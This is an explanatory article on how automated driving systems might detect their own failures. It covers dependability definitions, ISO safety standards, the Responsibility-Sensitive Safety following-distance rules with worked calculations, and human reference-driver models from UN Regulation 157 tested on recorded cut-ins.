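# Can a self-driving car detect its own failures? Self-monitoring and the definition of failure in driving

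## Failure, hazard and self-monitoring in automated driving

An automated driving system is the hardware and software that drive a vehicle in place of a human. Robotaxis run on these systems, and developers also build them for slow shuttles and motorway driving. A safe system has to drive acceptably and detect when it is failing to, so that it can slow down, stop or ask a person for help.

In an ordinary car that second job falls to the driver. SAE International (2021), an engineering standards body, and the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) jointly defined the usual scale of driving automation, which runs up to Level 5. At Levels 1 and 2 a human watches the road and corrects the machine. According to *Supporting Safe Decision Making Through Holistic System-Level Representations & Monitoring* (Nolte, Jatzkowski and colleagues, 2020), a system at Level 3 or above has to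 monitor its own performance at all times. A Level 4 car drives with no human supervision, so if it overlooks a pedestrian and does not register the oversight, nobody aboard has the job of correcting it.

### The parts of a driving system

Most descriptions of automated driving systems follow the path of the data, starting with the sensors. These are cameras, radar and often lidar, which measures distance with laser pulses. Perception uses their signals to estimate what is around the vehicle now, such as a cyclist 30 metres ahead in the same lane. Prediction estimates what the cyclist may do next. The driving policy, which many engineers call planning, then selects an action, such as holding back, overtaking or stopping. Control turns that decision into steering, braking and acceleration. Some newer designs train one large network to go from sensor data to driving in a single step, which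 leaves engineers fewer intermediate results to inspect.

Every component after the sensors in a self-driving car works from an internal picture of the street, which is always incomplete. Sensors have a limited range, and one object can hide another. *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* (Koopman and Widen, 2024) also notes that not every radar pulse produces a return.

Fallback is the action the system takes when it cannot continue driving safely. It may hand the driving to a person or bring the vehicle to a minimal risk condition, typically a stop in a reasonably safe place. The system can start a fallback only if one of its components detects that something is wrong.

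An automated driving system's operational design domain is the set of roads, weather and other conditions in which its makers designed it to drive. BSI's *Operational design domain (ODD)* (2023) adopts SAE's definition, which allows for limits of geography, time of day and traffic. ASAM, an association that develops standards for vehicle testing, gives the example of a motorway system confined to four-lane divided roads in dry conditions. Only a Level 5 system would have no such limits.

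Such a limit protects people only if something enforces it. Pilots are supposed to judge whether the weather is too bad to fly. Koopman and Widen argue that an automated vehicle must take over this judgment by default. It should refuse to start a trip outside its domain, and it needs an acceptably safe response when an unforeseen event pushes it out of the domain at short notice.

### Faults, errors and failures

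Computer engineers distinguished between failures, errors and faults long before robotaxis. The standard definitions are in *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, 2004). A failure is an event in which the service a system delivers deviates from correct service. An error is the part of the system's state that may lead to a failure. A fault is the actual or supposed cause of an error.

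Suppose developers trained a pedestrian detector on too few pictures of children in bulky winter coats. That gap is a fault, and it can lie dormant for years. When a child in such a coat stands at the kerb and the perception system outputs an empty pavement, the fault becomes active and the incorrect output is an error. If the car keeps its speed when it should have slowed, the error has become a failure of the vehicle. The chain repeats at every level, because the failure of one component acts as a fault in the next.

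Many errors never get that far. A second sensor may detect the missed child, or the error may disappear before anything depends on it. In *STEAM & MoSAFE*, Czarnecki and Kuwajima (2023) explain that missing an obstacle in one camera frame may delay braking for a moment, but slightly harder braking afterwards makes up for the delay. If the detector keeps missing the obstacle, eventually no braking is hard enough. They therefore describe dangerous errors as patterns over time, such as the total duration of missed detection during an approach.

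The definition of failure depends on what counts as "correct". Avižienis and colleagues judge correctness by what the system is for, which they do not equate with its written specification. A system can meet its specification and still do something unacceptable because the specification is at fault, and people may discover that fault only from its consequences. They conclude that failures "can be subjective and disputable".

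In driving, the dispute over what counts as failure starts early in the chain, at prediction. Czarnecki and Kuwajima point out that perception has a ground truth, such as whether a child was there, but prediction and planning do not. In their view, a prediction that omits a plausible turn by another car is an error, but someone has to decide which turns are plausible. Defining failure therefore requires a reference model, which is a stated standard of acceptable driving, such as a set of formal rules or a model of a careful human driver. Failure is then behaviour that falls short of that standard, whether or not anyone gets hurt.

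Avižienis and colleagues also classify failures as signalled or unsignalled. A failure is signalled if a detecting mechanism detects the loss of correct service and issues a warning, and unsignalled otherwise. The mechanism itself can fail by warning when nothing has failed (a false alarm) or by giving no warning when something has (a miss). In a vehicle, the component that checks for failures during driving is called a monitor.

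An unsignalled failure, which the system neither notices nor reports, could naturally be called a silent failure. In the taxonomy, though, that phrase means only that a component has stopped delivering any output. The two are almost opposites in practice, since a dead camera is fairly easy to notice, while a camera whose pictures the software misreads gives no such sign.

### Broken parts and working parts

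The car industry splits the same territory between two safety standards.

ISO 26262, the older standard, deals with malfunctions. Under its definitions, which Koopman and Widen set out, safety is the absence of unreasonable risk, harm is physical injury or damage to persons, and a hazard is a potential source of harm caused by malfunctioning behaviour. A system malfunctions when it departs from its design intent, for example because a wire breaks, a chip overheats, or a programming error sends the wrong braking command. Koopman and Widen note the underlying assumption that a system will be safe if it carries out its design intent perfectly.

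That is a lot to assume of a machine that has to interpret a street. ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2022), known as ISO 21448, covers systems whose parts all work as built but which still behave dangerously. ISO attributes this to functional insufficiencies. The specification may be inadequate, such as when it omits an uncommon road sign, or the technology may not perform well enough, such as when an object detector misses too many obstacles.

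An insufficiency has no effect until a triggering condition activates it. Czarnecki and Kuwajima describe an automated braking function whose triggering condition is bad weather or an odd-looking obstacle. The detector fails to report the obstacle, and the car does not brake. Whether harm follows depends on other facts about the scene, which may not affect the sensor data. They give the example of road friction, which affects whether the failure to brake leads to a crash but does not change the camera image.

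One of Koopman and Widen's real cases fits this pattern well. A robotaxi was following a long articulated bus. Its sensors picked up both halves of the bus, but its software tracked the front half and discarded the rear half, and the car ran into the rear half. On this account, no sensor had broken.

The difference between the standards matters for self-monitoring because a broken part usually leaves traces inside the car, such as a missing message or an impossible voltage, while a functional insufficiency may leave none. Each component can pass its own health check while the car heads for the bus. Learned perception makes this worse. Ferreira, Guérin and colleagues (2024) warn in *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions* that a neural network can give wrong outputs with high confidence, so its raw confidence scores cannot serve as a failure detector.

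In both standards, hazards arise from the behaviour of the vehicle, but drivers use the word for conditions on the road that can lead to harm if the vehicle does not respond to them, such as black ice or a child about to step off the kerb. A "missed hazard" is a hazard in the drivers' sense.

### Known and unknown scenarios

ISO 21448 also sorts driving scenarios into four areas, according to whether a scenario is hazardous and whether it is known. A hazardous scenario is one that causes hazardous behaviour by the vehicle. Known hazardous scenarios are more tractable because engineers can reproduce them, change the design and test again. Much of the work under the standard consists of finding unknown hazardous scenarios, which nobody has yet thought of or come across, before customers encounter them.

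Reichenbächer, Hipp and Bringmann (2024), in *Statistical Modelling of Driving Scenarios in Road Traffic using Fleet Data*, stress that the size of an area on the map represents the number of scenarios in it, not their risk. A thousand situations that almost never occur may matter less than one that occurs every rainy evening. There is also no agreed way to measure the unknown area. *Is Scenario Generation Ready for SOTIF?* (2023), a review of methods for generating test scenarios, counts 16 suggested methods for evaluating the remaining risk but finds none for working out how many hazardous scenarios are left or how often they occur. The standard therefore requires manufacturers to define, before release, a process for monitoring vehicles in use, because some unknowns are expected to surface only after release.

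"Known" here means known to the engineers, not necessarily to the car. A team may have documented low sun behind a pedestrian crossing in detail, yet the vehicle may detect nothing unusual when it drives into that scene. A monitor may also react correctly to something its designers never imagined.

### Three questions about one street

Asking what went wrong in an incident means asking at least three questions: whether harm occurred, whether the system fell short of a standard, and whether any component registered a failure while the vehicle was driving. A monitor can raise a false alarm, so a yes to the third question does not guarantee that there was a failure.

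In an invented example, an automated car approaches a line of parked cars, and a child is standing out of sight behind one of them. The automated car needs half a second to react and then brakes at 8 metres per second squared, so its stopping distance in metres is 0.5*v* + *v*²/16, where *v* is its speed in metres per second. That comes to about 8.5 metres at 30 km/h and 19 metres at 50 km/h. If the reference model requires a car passing parked vehicles to be able to stop for anyone who steps out 12 metres ahead, the automated car meets the standard at 30 km/h but not at 50 km/h.

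| What happens | Harm? | Fell short? | Failure registered? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The car passes at 30 km/h and the child stays put. | No | No | No |
| The same, but a reflection on a wet windscreen sets off the monitor. | No | No | Yes |
| The car passes at 30 km/h. The child runs out 6 metres ahead, and the car brakes at once but hits the child at about 23 km/h. | Yes | No | No |
| The same, with a monitor that counts every collision as a failure. | Yes | No | Yes |
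| The car passes at 50 km/h and the child stays put. | No | Yes | No |
| The same, but a monitor compares the speed with the stretch of road in view and reports that the car is too fast. | No | Yes | Yes |
| The car passes at 50 km/h. The child steps out 12 metres ahead, and the car hits the child at about 38 km/h and logs an unavoidable collision. | Yes | Yes | No |
| The same, but the monitor reports that the car was too fast. | Yes | Yes | Yes |

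All eight combinations are possible, so answering one question doesn't answer the other two. The uneventful drive at 50 km/h deserves the most attention. The car behaved as it did in the version that looked fatal, and the outcome differed only because the child chose to stay put. There will be no crash report. If the monitor didn't detect anything either, the car may keep driving that way past parked cars until a child does step out.

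Changing the standard can also change the middle column. If the 12-metre rule is replaced with one that only requires a car to obey a posted limit of 50 km/h, the fast drive is no longer a failure, even though nothing in the street has changed.

Real incidents are messier, but the same questions help to analyze them. In a case that Koopman and Widen describe, another vehicle struck a pedestrian and threw the person into the path of a robotaxi, which braked hard but also hit the pedestrian. The robotaxi stopped, lost track of the pedestrian, and then pulled over, dragging the person underneath. The pedestrian was clearly harmed. Whether the robotaxi fell short before it hit the pedestrian is arguable, and Koopman and Widen say only that more defensive driving might have avoided the collision. They are much firmer about the decision to pull over, because a vehicle that has just struck someone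 should not move again without establishing where that person is. Once a vehicle has lost track of a person, nothing in its internal picture indicates that it is dragging one. The company presented the episode as an unforeseeable freak event, which amounts to denying that the robotaxi fell short.

A useful monitor must avoid false alarms as well as missed failures. A monitor that always reported a failure would never miss one, but the car would never go anywhere, or would keep stopping where it should not. Stopped cars can also cause harm. Emergency services in San Francisco reported at least 55 cases of robotaxis interfering with their work, and one way this happens is when vehicles immobilise themselves to avoid a crash.

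To be right every time, a self-monitor would have to apply the reference model to what is actually in the street, but it has only the vehicle's own data. *Coordinating Stakeholders in the Consideration of Performance Indicators and Respective Interface Requirements* (Schubert, Loba and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this difficulty at a pedestrian crossing. Safety engineers would like to monitor the probability that the car misses a pedestrian. The car cannot measure that probability directly as it drives, so the engineers use estimates of the perception model's uncertainty, along with the weather, the time of day and the vehicle's speed. These substitutes can be informative, but they are not equivalent to the probability itself. The central question about self-monitoring is whether any arrangement of monitors could report a failure whenever the system falls short, and only then.

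## Failure as the breaking of a formal safety rule

A monitor can apply a reference model only if a computer can evaluate it, and "drive with reasonable care" is too vague for that. The best-known attempt to define the phrase mathematically is Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), from Mobileye, a company that makes driver-assistance and self-driving systems. *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua, 2017) introduced RSS as a set of rules for how much distance a car must keep from other road users and how it must react when that distance becomes too small. If RSS is the reference model, a car fails whenever it breaks one of these rules.

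Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues wanted an alternative to proving safety by the number of miles driven. Human drivers in the United States have roughly one fatal accident per million hours of driving. The researchers estimate that showing an automated car is a thousand times safer would take about 30 billion miles, and that those miles would have to be driven again after changing even one line of the planning code.

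### Never causing an accident

Under RSS, Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues require that a car never cause an accident and that it be careful enough to make up for other people's reasonable mistakes. They do not require that it never be in a crash, because a car can guarantee that only by staying off the road. In the middle lane of a busy motorway, for example, it may have nowhere to go if a neighbouring vehicle swerves into it. They present their goal as one interpretation of the duty of care in tort law. Drivers cannot plan for the worst that other people could physically do, so they make reasonable assumptions about the worst that other people will do.

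The model formalises five everyday rules. A driver should not hit the car in front, cut in recklessly or insist on right of way. They should take care where visibility is poor, and avoid any crash they can without causing another.

For each pair of vehicles, RSS defines a safe distance along the road and a safe distance sideways. The situation is dangerous only when both distances are too short. Two cars travelling side by side, for example, are too close lengthwise but are in no danger while each keeps to its lane. In a dangerous situation, RSS prescribes a proper response that depends on which distance became too short last. Neighbouring cars that drift towards each other must stop drifting, and a car that closes up on another from behind must brake.

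A dangerous situation is not in itself a failure, because another driver may have created it. Responsibility for a crash falls on whoever did not make the proper response. *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety* (2022), a later introduction to the model's logic, therefore treats each rule as a safety condition paired with the response the car must make when that condition no longer holds.

### The safe following distance

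The simplest rule covers one car following another in a single lane. Suppose the car ahead suddenly brakes at b_max, the hardest braking the rule allows for. The car behind is travelling at speed v_r and takes a response time ρ to start braking. In the worst case, it accelerates at a rate a during that time, so it travels v_r·ρ + ½·a·ρ² and reaches a speed of v_r + a·ρ. If it then brakes at b_min, it needs a further (v_r + a·ρ)²/(2·b_min) to stop.

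The car ahead does not stop on the spot. From speed v_f it travels another v_f²/(2·b_max), and the follower can use that stretch of road too. The required gap is the difference:

d = v_r·ρ + ½·a·ρ² + (v_r + a·ρ)²/(2·b_min) − v_f²/(2·b_max)

If the result is negative, the required gap is zero. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues prove this formula. They need to compare only the two stopping points because they assume that b_min is smaller than b_max. The car ahead then slows faster, so the gap is smallest either at the start or after both cars have stopped.

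The guarantee extends to a whole journey by induction. A car with a safe gap cannot hit the car ahead until the gap becomes unsafe. The proper response then either restores a safe gap or stops the car, which may not set off again until the gap is safe. Once the gap is safe, the same argument applies again.

If two cars are both travelling at 20 m/s (72 km/h), with ρ = 1 s, a = 2 m/s² and b_min = 4 m/s², the follower needs 20 + 1 + 60.5 = 81.5 metres to stop. How much of that distance it must keep as a gap depends on how hard it assumes the car ahead will brake.

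| Assumed hardest braking by the car ahead | Required gap | A car that keeps a 50 m gap |
|---|---|---|
| 6 m/s² | 48.2 m | Passes |
| 8 m/s² | 56.5 m | Fails |
| Stops dead | 81.5 m | Fails |

A car following 50 metres behind another therefore breaks the rule under only one of the two assumptions, even though the road and brakes are the same. The two-second rule taught to learner drivers gives only 40 metres at this speed, which is too short in every row of the table.

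Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues acknowledge this dependence. A high value of b_max covers more of what real drivers might do but makes the car drive more cautiously. At the extreme, the car would treat every vehicle ahead as if it were standing still, and traffic could not flow normally. They want regulation to set the values, which could differ between robots and humans and between dry and icy roads.

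### Right of way and hidden road users

At a junction, a car without priority must be able to stop before it enters the route of the car with priority. But priority does not entitle the second car to hit the first. For example, if a car is stuck in the junction after its light has turned red, a driver approaching on green with enough room to stop must brake.

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues apply the same idea to pedestrians. When a pedestrian at a crossing has a red light and an approaching car has a green one, the car may assume that the pedestrian will stay on the pavement, so it can drive at normal speed. If the pedestrian steps out while the car is still a safe distance away, the car must brake. If the pedestrian steps out later and the car hits them, the car is not responsible. On a typical residential street, the pedestrian has priority and the car must be much more cautious.

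It is harder to write rules for road users the car can't see. A car that assumed somebody behind every wall was moving at the worst possible speed could never pull out of a side road. RSS therefore lets the car assume that hidden road users stay within certain speeds, which depend on the place and on who has priority. The car is then allowed to pass a row of parked vehicles faster if the regulator assumes that a hidden child could plausibly come out only at a low speed.

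The car may also assume that the driver ahead is behaving properly. Suppose it is following another car at 30 m/s, and that car swerves at the last moment to avoid a stationary vehicle. Even braking at 10 m/s², the follower would need about 45 metres to stop, and motorway drivers commonly leave much less. RSS does not require it to leave that much, so it may run into the stationary vehicle without being responsible. The driver who swerved broke a rule but was not in the collision. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues accept that such an accident may have no clearly responsible party. They prove that no collisions would occur if all road users followed the rules.

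### Computing a breach while driving

RSS suits self-monitoring because every quantity in the following-distance formula is either fixed in advance or describes the present, so the car does not have to guess what the driver ahead intends. In Mobileye's description, the car brakes as soon as the gap falls below the minimum and keeps braking until it has restored the gap or stopped. The car can also check each road user separately and obey the strictest of the resulting limits, which keeps the calculation manageable in heavy traffic.

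In the worked example with b_max = 8 m/s², suppose the follower is 57 metres back, just far enough to satisfy the rule. The car ahead slows gently from 20 to 18 m/s. The required gap rises to about 61 metres, so the situation becomes dangerous almost at once. For one second the follower may do anything except accelerate harder than 2 m/s². It must then brake at 4 m/s² or more until the gap is safe again. If it is not braking after that second, a monitor can record a failure and the exact time it began, even if the two cars never come close to colliding.

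The same calculation can also be used after an accident. *Adaptive Stress Testing with Reward Augmentation for Autonomous Vehicle Validation*, a 2019 paper on searching for failures in simulation, uses a subset of the RSS rules to formally define which party is responsible for an accident.

The safety check depends on accurate inputs. In the example, if perception overestimates the speed of the car ahead by 2 m/s, the required gap is calculated as about 51 metres instead of 56.5, and a car following at 53 metres registers no breach. If ice limits the following car's braking to 2 m/s², it needs a gap of 117 metres.

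The car also needs to know the road layout. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues describe a stopped vehicle 150 metres ahead of a car travelling at 30 m/s. If the vehicle is in the car's lane and there is no time to change lanes, the car should start braking at about 3 m/s². If the vehicle is at the roadside, the car doesn't need to brake hard. An error of 5 metres in the vehicle's position, less than 3.5% of the distance, is enough to make the car mistake one situation for the other.

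The distance calculation leaves out any object that perception misses altogether. The robotaxi that tracked only the front half of an articulated bus could have computed a safe gap to that half while running into the rear half. Mobileye uses separate camera and radar-lidar channels to make misses rare, but the distance rule cannot detect a miss when one occurs.

### Does perception have a ground truth?

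Mobileye argues that failures of perception and failures of the driving policy need different treatment because only perception has a ground truth. Czarnecki and Kuwajima draw the same contrast. Two people may disagree about whether the car should yield at a junction or go first. After an accident, they also know the outcome, which was unknown when the car had to act.

A safer driving policy is not always better. On a residential road with parked vehicles on both sides, the safest car would crawl along in case a child on a fast electric bike shot out. People don't drive like that, because society accepts some risk in exchange for getting around.

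Mobileye concludes that regulators should formally define "reasonable risk", which settles what counts as a failure of the driving policy, and then set an acceptable mean time between failures. It suggests starting from the human level, which it puts at about 500,000 miles. That figure makes sense only as the average distance between crashes or similar events, since nobody records how often human drivers follow too closely. It therefore can't be compared with how often a self-driving car breaks the rules. For its own driving policy, Mobileye aims for no failures, reasoning that a car that follows RSS never causes an accident.

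The claim about perception is correct but incomplete. Whether a car was there is a matter of fact, but that fact alone does not determine whether missing it counts as a failure. Counting every missed detection would not be useful, since a self-driving car can make up for a single missed camera frame by braking slightly harder.

Mobileye instead defines a perception error as one that "inevitably leads to a crash". This keeps the number of errors manageable but loses much of the ground truth for identifying them. To decide whether a crash was inevitable, an investigator has to work out how the driving policy would have reacted, how much grip the road offered and what other people would have done. Mobileye itself says this "what would happen next" reasoning is open to interpretation. The definition also excludes perception failures that happen not to cause a crash, such as overlooking a child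 at the kerb who stays put.

The 2017 paper by Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues contains a better candidate for a definition of failure. It defines a safety-critical miss as a dangerous situation that the sensing system treats as non-dangerous. It calls the opposite mistake a ghost, which can make the car brake hard for no reason with someone close behind. Neither definition requires a crash, so a miss that by luck doesn't lead to one can count as a failure.

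However, the chosen parameters still determine which perception errors count as dangerous. Suppose the true gap in the worked example is 50 metres and perception reports 58. With b_max at 8 m/s², the car needs 56.5 metres, so the error hides a breach and is a safety-critical miss. With b_max at 6 m/s², the car needs only 48.2 metres, so both figures are sufficient and the error makes no difference. Perception can be checked against what was actually in the street, but deciding which of its errors matter requires a reference model, as it does for the driving policy.

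### Writing the assumptions down

If the verdict depends on assumptions about other road users, developers should at least have to state them. The engineering association IEEE (2022) published a standard for this purpose, IEEE 2846, in April 2022 and has since amended it. For a set of common driving scenarios, the standard lists the minimum assumptions about other road users' behaviour that developers must consider when they build a safety-related model such as RSS. They cover "reasonably foreseeable" behaviour, which slides from IEEE's working group define as behaviour that is technically possible and has a credible or measurable rate of occurrence.

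In the car-following scenario, developers assume that the road user ahead will not brake harder than some maximum. At a junction with a blocked view, they must also make assumptions about the acceleration, braking and heading of road users the car cannot see. The slides express these limits as symbols, without numbers. A companion document, IEEE (2024), offers methods for choosing and checking values.

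The choice of values can change whether a car is judged to have broken the rule. The working group's slides list published measurements of pedestrian speed, including an average of 1.5 m/s at one type of crossing and a maximum of 4.6 m/s for people crossing elsewhere. A person standing 2 metres from the car's path would reach it in 1.3 seconds at the lower speed and 0.4 seconds at the higher.

As of the January 2022 slides, IEEE's working group knew of only two such limits set by regulators. German rules let an automated vehicle assume that vehicles ahead will brake at no more than 10 m/s². That limit would raise the required gap in the worked example to 61.5 metres, so the car following at 50 metres would fail. A United Nations regulation on automated lane keeping treats any need to brake harder than 5 m/s² as an emergency, which the group read as an implicit limit on what is foreseeable.

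The IEEE standard excludes errors of perception and prediction, and compliance is not meant to guarantee the safety of the whole system. A car can therefore meet the standard even if it fails to detect a pedestrian.

### Criticism of the model and its parameters

Some of the criticism concerns the proofs. Roohi, Kaur and colleagues (2018), in *Self-Driving Vehicle Verification Towards a Benchmark*, rewrote the basic rules for straight roads in precise mathematical terms and found several inconsistencies in the original specification. They knew of no automatic verification tool that could express the problem, let alone check the handwritten proofs, and they offered the problem to toolmakers as a challenge.

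Koopman, Osyk and Weast (2019), in *Autonomous Vehicles Meet the Physical World*, found that the following-distance formula can fail to rule out a collision because it compares the positions of the two cars only after they have stopped. Suppose a car at 30 m/s comes up behind one at 20 m/s, and both start braking at the same instant, the follower at 8 m/s² and the car ahead at 3 m/s². The follower would stop after about 56 metres and the other car after about 67, so the formula requires no gap between them. But the follower gains 10 metres before their speeds match, so it hits the other car if it started 5 metres behind.

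The original proof excludes this case by assuming that the follower brakes less hard than the car ahead. It can arise when engineers replace those cautious limits with the actual braking ability of particular vehicles. Koopman and colleagues extended the formula to cover it.

The meaning of b_min has also shifted between publications. Koopman and colleagues describe it as the follower's minimum braking capability. In *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety* it is the hardest braking that is still comfortable, while Mobileye's *Implementing the RSS Model on NHTSA Pre-Crash Scenarios* describes it as the minimum reasonable force a human driver is likely to use. If b_min in the worked example rises from a comfortable 4 m/s² to an emergency 8 m/s², the required gap drops from 56.5 to about 26 metres. Mobileye's follow-up paper, *Vision Zero* (2019), partly addresses this difficulty by extending the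 guarantees to any braking profile, including one in which braking builds up smoothly.

The most serious objection is that no single set of values suits every road. Koopman and colleagues calculated the required gap between two cars travelling at 25 m/s (90 km/h) with different braking abilities. It ranged from 1.4 metres, for a follower with excellent brakes behind a car with very poor ones, to 727 metres, for a follower on ice behind a car with superb grip. When both cars could brake fairly well, it was about 40 metres. If a car assumes ordinary conditions, the rule can't guarantee safety on ice, but always allowing for the worst case would make the car useless on a dry summer day.

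Sensor readings also contain random errors, and a run of bad readings is always possible, so the proof cannot hold for a real car with complete certainty. Some events violate the proof's assumptions. A boulder might fall in front of the lead car and stop it faster than any brakes could, or a lorry might spill its load and make the road slippery in the middle of a stop.

Koopman and colleagues propose fixing RSS by dividing the operational design domain into many small segments, such as flat dry motorway or icy hill, and proving the rule separately for the range of conditions in each. The car would then switch between segments as conditions change. Intel, which owned Mobileye at the time, paid for their research and employed Weast, who later surveyed the wider criticism of RSS in Elli and Weast (2021), *Towards a Formal Model for Safe and Scalable Automated Vehicle Decision-Making*.

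A segment can also reflect what experience suggests is coming. If a ball rolls into the street, the car switches to a segment in which it expects a child to follow and drives very slowly. In near-freezing weather, it can switch to cautious settings before it reaches a bridge, even if it has not detected any ice.

Koopman and colleagues acknowledge that this may look like moving the uncertainty elsewhere. They argue that it separates what engineers can prove, safety within a segment, from what remains a matter of probability, whether the car has selected the right segment. They left the mathematics of that selection to future work. A monitor that checks the following distance has the same uncertainty. If the car selects the dry-road segment on an iced-over bridge, the monitor will classify a distance that is too short for ice as safe.

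## Failure as doing worse than a careful human driver

RSS checks a car against fixed rules about distance and braking, regardless of what a person would have done in its place. Under the main alternative, a car fails if it has a crash that a careful human driver would have avoided.

Engineers can use a simulation to judge whether a human driver would have avoided an automated car's crash. They reconstruct the movements of the other road users and replace the automated car with one driven by a mathematical model of a human. If the modelled driver avoids the crash, the automated car should have avoided it too, but if the modelled driver also crashes, the automated car's crash is excusable.

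Like RSS, this reference driver has adjustable settings. Engineers must decide when it notices danger, how long it takes to react, how hard it brakes, when it takes over, and how fast the car is going at that point.

*The Application of Driver Models in the Safety Assessment of Autonomous Vehicles* (2023), a survey of such models, distinguishes two qualities that the usual phrase "careful and competent" combines. It defines care as timely awareness of risk and competence as driving skill, which shows mainly in critical moments. A driver can have one without the other, and too much care makes a car drive too timidly to be useful.

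### The two drivers in UN Regulation 157

UN Regulation 157 governs automated lane keeping systems, which drive at Level 3 on motorways. It originally capped their speed at 60 km/h. The regulation came into force in January 2021, and United Nations treaty records list 57 parties to it. In *Driver models for the definition of safety requirements of automated vehicles*, Mattas, Albano and colleagues (2022) call it the first global regulation on the approval of automated driving systems.

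An annex to the regulation, from the UN Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE), classes a dangerous situation as preventable if a simulated "competent and careful human driver" could handle it, and as unpreventable otherwise. The annex covers vehicles that cut in and vehicles ahead that swerve out of the lane or brake suddenly. It offers two driver models as guidance, and they represent quite different ideas of careful driving.

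One model represents a driver who reacts to emergencies. When a vehicle in the next lane drifts sideways, this driver does nothing until the vehicle's centre is more than 0.375 metres from the middle of its lane, since drivers normally wander that much. The driver then takes 0.4 seconds to recognise the risk and another 0.75 seconds to start braking. The braking builds up over 0.6 seconds to 0.774 g (about 7.6 m/s²), which is an emergency stop. The driver brakes only if the time to collision (the gap divided by the closing speed) is under 2 seconds.

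The other model represents a driver who anticipates, so it checks whether the two vehicles are on course to collide as soon as the neighbouring vehicle moves sideways. If they are, it calculates the gap it needs with the RSS following-distance formula, without the allowance for accelerating during the reaction time. It uses a reaction time of 0.75 seconds and assumes that the other vehicle brakes at 7 m/s².

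The model does this calculation twice, once for comfortable braking (4 m/s², plus a 2-metre margin) and once for the driver's hardest braking (6 m/s²). As the gap shrinks from the longer comfortable-braking distance towards the shorter hardest-braking distance, the driver brakes more firmly, up to 4 m/s². A further calculation raises the braking towards 6 m/s² if a collision is imminent. At 30 m/s behind a vehicle doing 20 m/s, the anticipating driver starts to brake gently at a gap of about 110 metres.

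A hypothetical cut-in shows how much the two models differ. An automated car travelling at 30 m/s is catching up with a vehicle travelling at 20 m/s in the next lane. The sides of the vehicles are 1.6 metres apart. When the gap along the road is 24 metres, the slower vehicle starts to move into the car's lane at a steady 0.8 m/s.

The slower vehicle needs about half a second to leave its 0.375-metre zone, and the reactive driver starts braking 1.15 seconds after that. By then the gap is only about 8 metres, and the driver needs about 9.5 metres to slow by the extra 10 m/s, so it crashes and the cut-in counts as unpreventable. The anticipating driver starts braking 0.75 seconds into the cut-in, with 16.5 metres left. Even at a comfortable 4 m/s², it needs only about 14 metres, so the same cut-in counts as preventable. If an automated car hit the slower vehicle, the crash would be excused under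 the reactive model but not under the anticipating one, although both models are in the same annex.

### Testing the models against real drivers

Mattas and colleagues at the European Commission's Joint Research Centre developed the anticipating model. They compared it with the reactive driver, a simulated driver that follows RSS, and a simpler formula from the main text of Regulation 157. Under that formula, once the other vehicle is 0.3 metres over the lane marking, the automated car must avoid a crash if the time to collision is longer than 0.35 seconds plus the time it takes to halve the speed difference by decelerating at 6 m/s².

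The researchers picked out the 99 most severe cut-ins from drone recordings of traffic on German motorways and tested each model on them. The human drivers had avoided a crash in all 99, so a model that crashed had wrongly classified the cut-in as unpreventable. The researchers also ran the models on 243,897 pairs of vehicles in neighbouring lanes where neither vehicle left its lane, and counted any braking as unnecessary.

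| Model | Cut-ins wrongly called unpreventable (of 99) | Pairs with unnecessary braking (of 243,897) |
|---|---|---|
| Reactive driver | 9 | 3 |
| Regulation 157 formula | 14 | 0 |
| RSS driver | 0 | 786 |
| Anticipating driver | 0 | 15,782 |

No human driver braked harder than 3 m/s² in the cut-ins that the reactive driver and the formula got wrong. The human drivers had seen the cut-in coming and eased off early. A model that reacts only once there is an emergency can't do this, so a standard based on it excuses crashes that ordinary drivers avoid without much effort.

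As a trade-off for its perfect score, the anticipating driver braked in about 6% of the pairs where nothing happened. Mattas and colleagues note that most of this braking was mild, while the RSS driver braked less often but much harder. Real drivers slowed at some point in 190,063 of the pairs, though we can't tell why from the recordings.

These results deserve some caution, partly because the researchers were testing their own model. All 99 cut-ins were also avoidable, so a model that called every cut-in preventable would also have scored perfectly. Recordings without crashes can show that a model excuses too much, but not that it blames drivers for unavoidable crashes. The study's reactive driver also waits until the other vehicle has moved a further 0.72 metres sideways, whereas the annex specifies a wait of 0.4 seconds. The two are equal only at a sideways speed of 1.8 m/s. In slower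 cut-ins the study's driver brakes later than the annex describes, which may account for some of its nine mistakes.

*Validation of human benchmark models for Automated Driving System approval* (Olleja, Markkula and Bärgman, 2024) put the annex's models through a harder test, using 38 near-crashes from a large American study that had fitted volunteers' cars with cameras and radar. In each one, another vehicle had cut in abruptly and the driver had braked to avoid it. The researchers reconstructed both vehicles' movements, replaced the driver's braking with constant speed, and simulated how each model would have responded. With no braking at all, 24 of the 38 events would have ended in a crash.

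The reactive driver braked in 34 of the 38 events and crashed in three. It braked later than the human in 27 of those 34, and its median delay across all 34 was half a second. The anticipating driver braked in all 38 events and never crashed. It braked earlier than the human in 28 of them, by more than 2 seconds in five, and its median lead across all 38 was 0.7 seconds. It once braked for a vehicle that was still two lanes away.

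In all three crashes, the other vehicle moved across quickly. People respond faster when a situation is more urgent, but the reactive driver always takes 1.15 seconds. In those three events, an automated car that crashed would pass a test based on the reactive driver but fail one based on the anticipating driver. The real drivers avoided crashing, but they weren't obviously exceptional. Two-thirds were under 35, and Olleja and colleagues suspect the sample was average or slightly worse than average.

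Olleja and colleagues conclude that the reactive driver is neither competent nor careful, but they also worry that the anticipating driver is too careful. Suppose a vehicle wobbles slightly within its lane, straightens up and then swerves across two seconds later. The anticipating driver may already have slowed for the wobble, and so avoid a crash that a careful human could not. An automated car that did crash would then be at fault under the regulation. This is a real problem, but an overly strict model seems better than an overly lenient one, because making cars brake too often is less serious than approving cars that crash where people don't.

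### Waymo's attentive driver

Waymo, which operates robotaxis in the United States, has built its own reference driver called NIEON, short for a non-impaired driver with eyes on the conflict. This driver is never drunk, drowsy or looking at a phone, so it is a stricter standard than the average driver.

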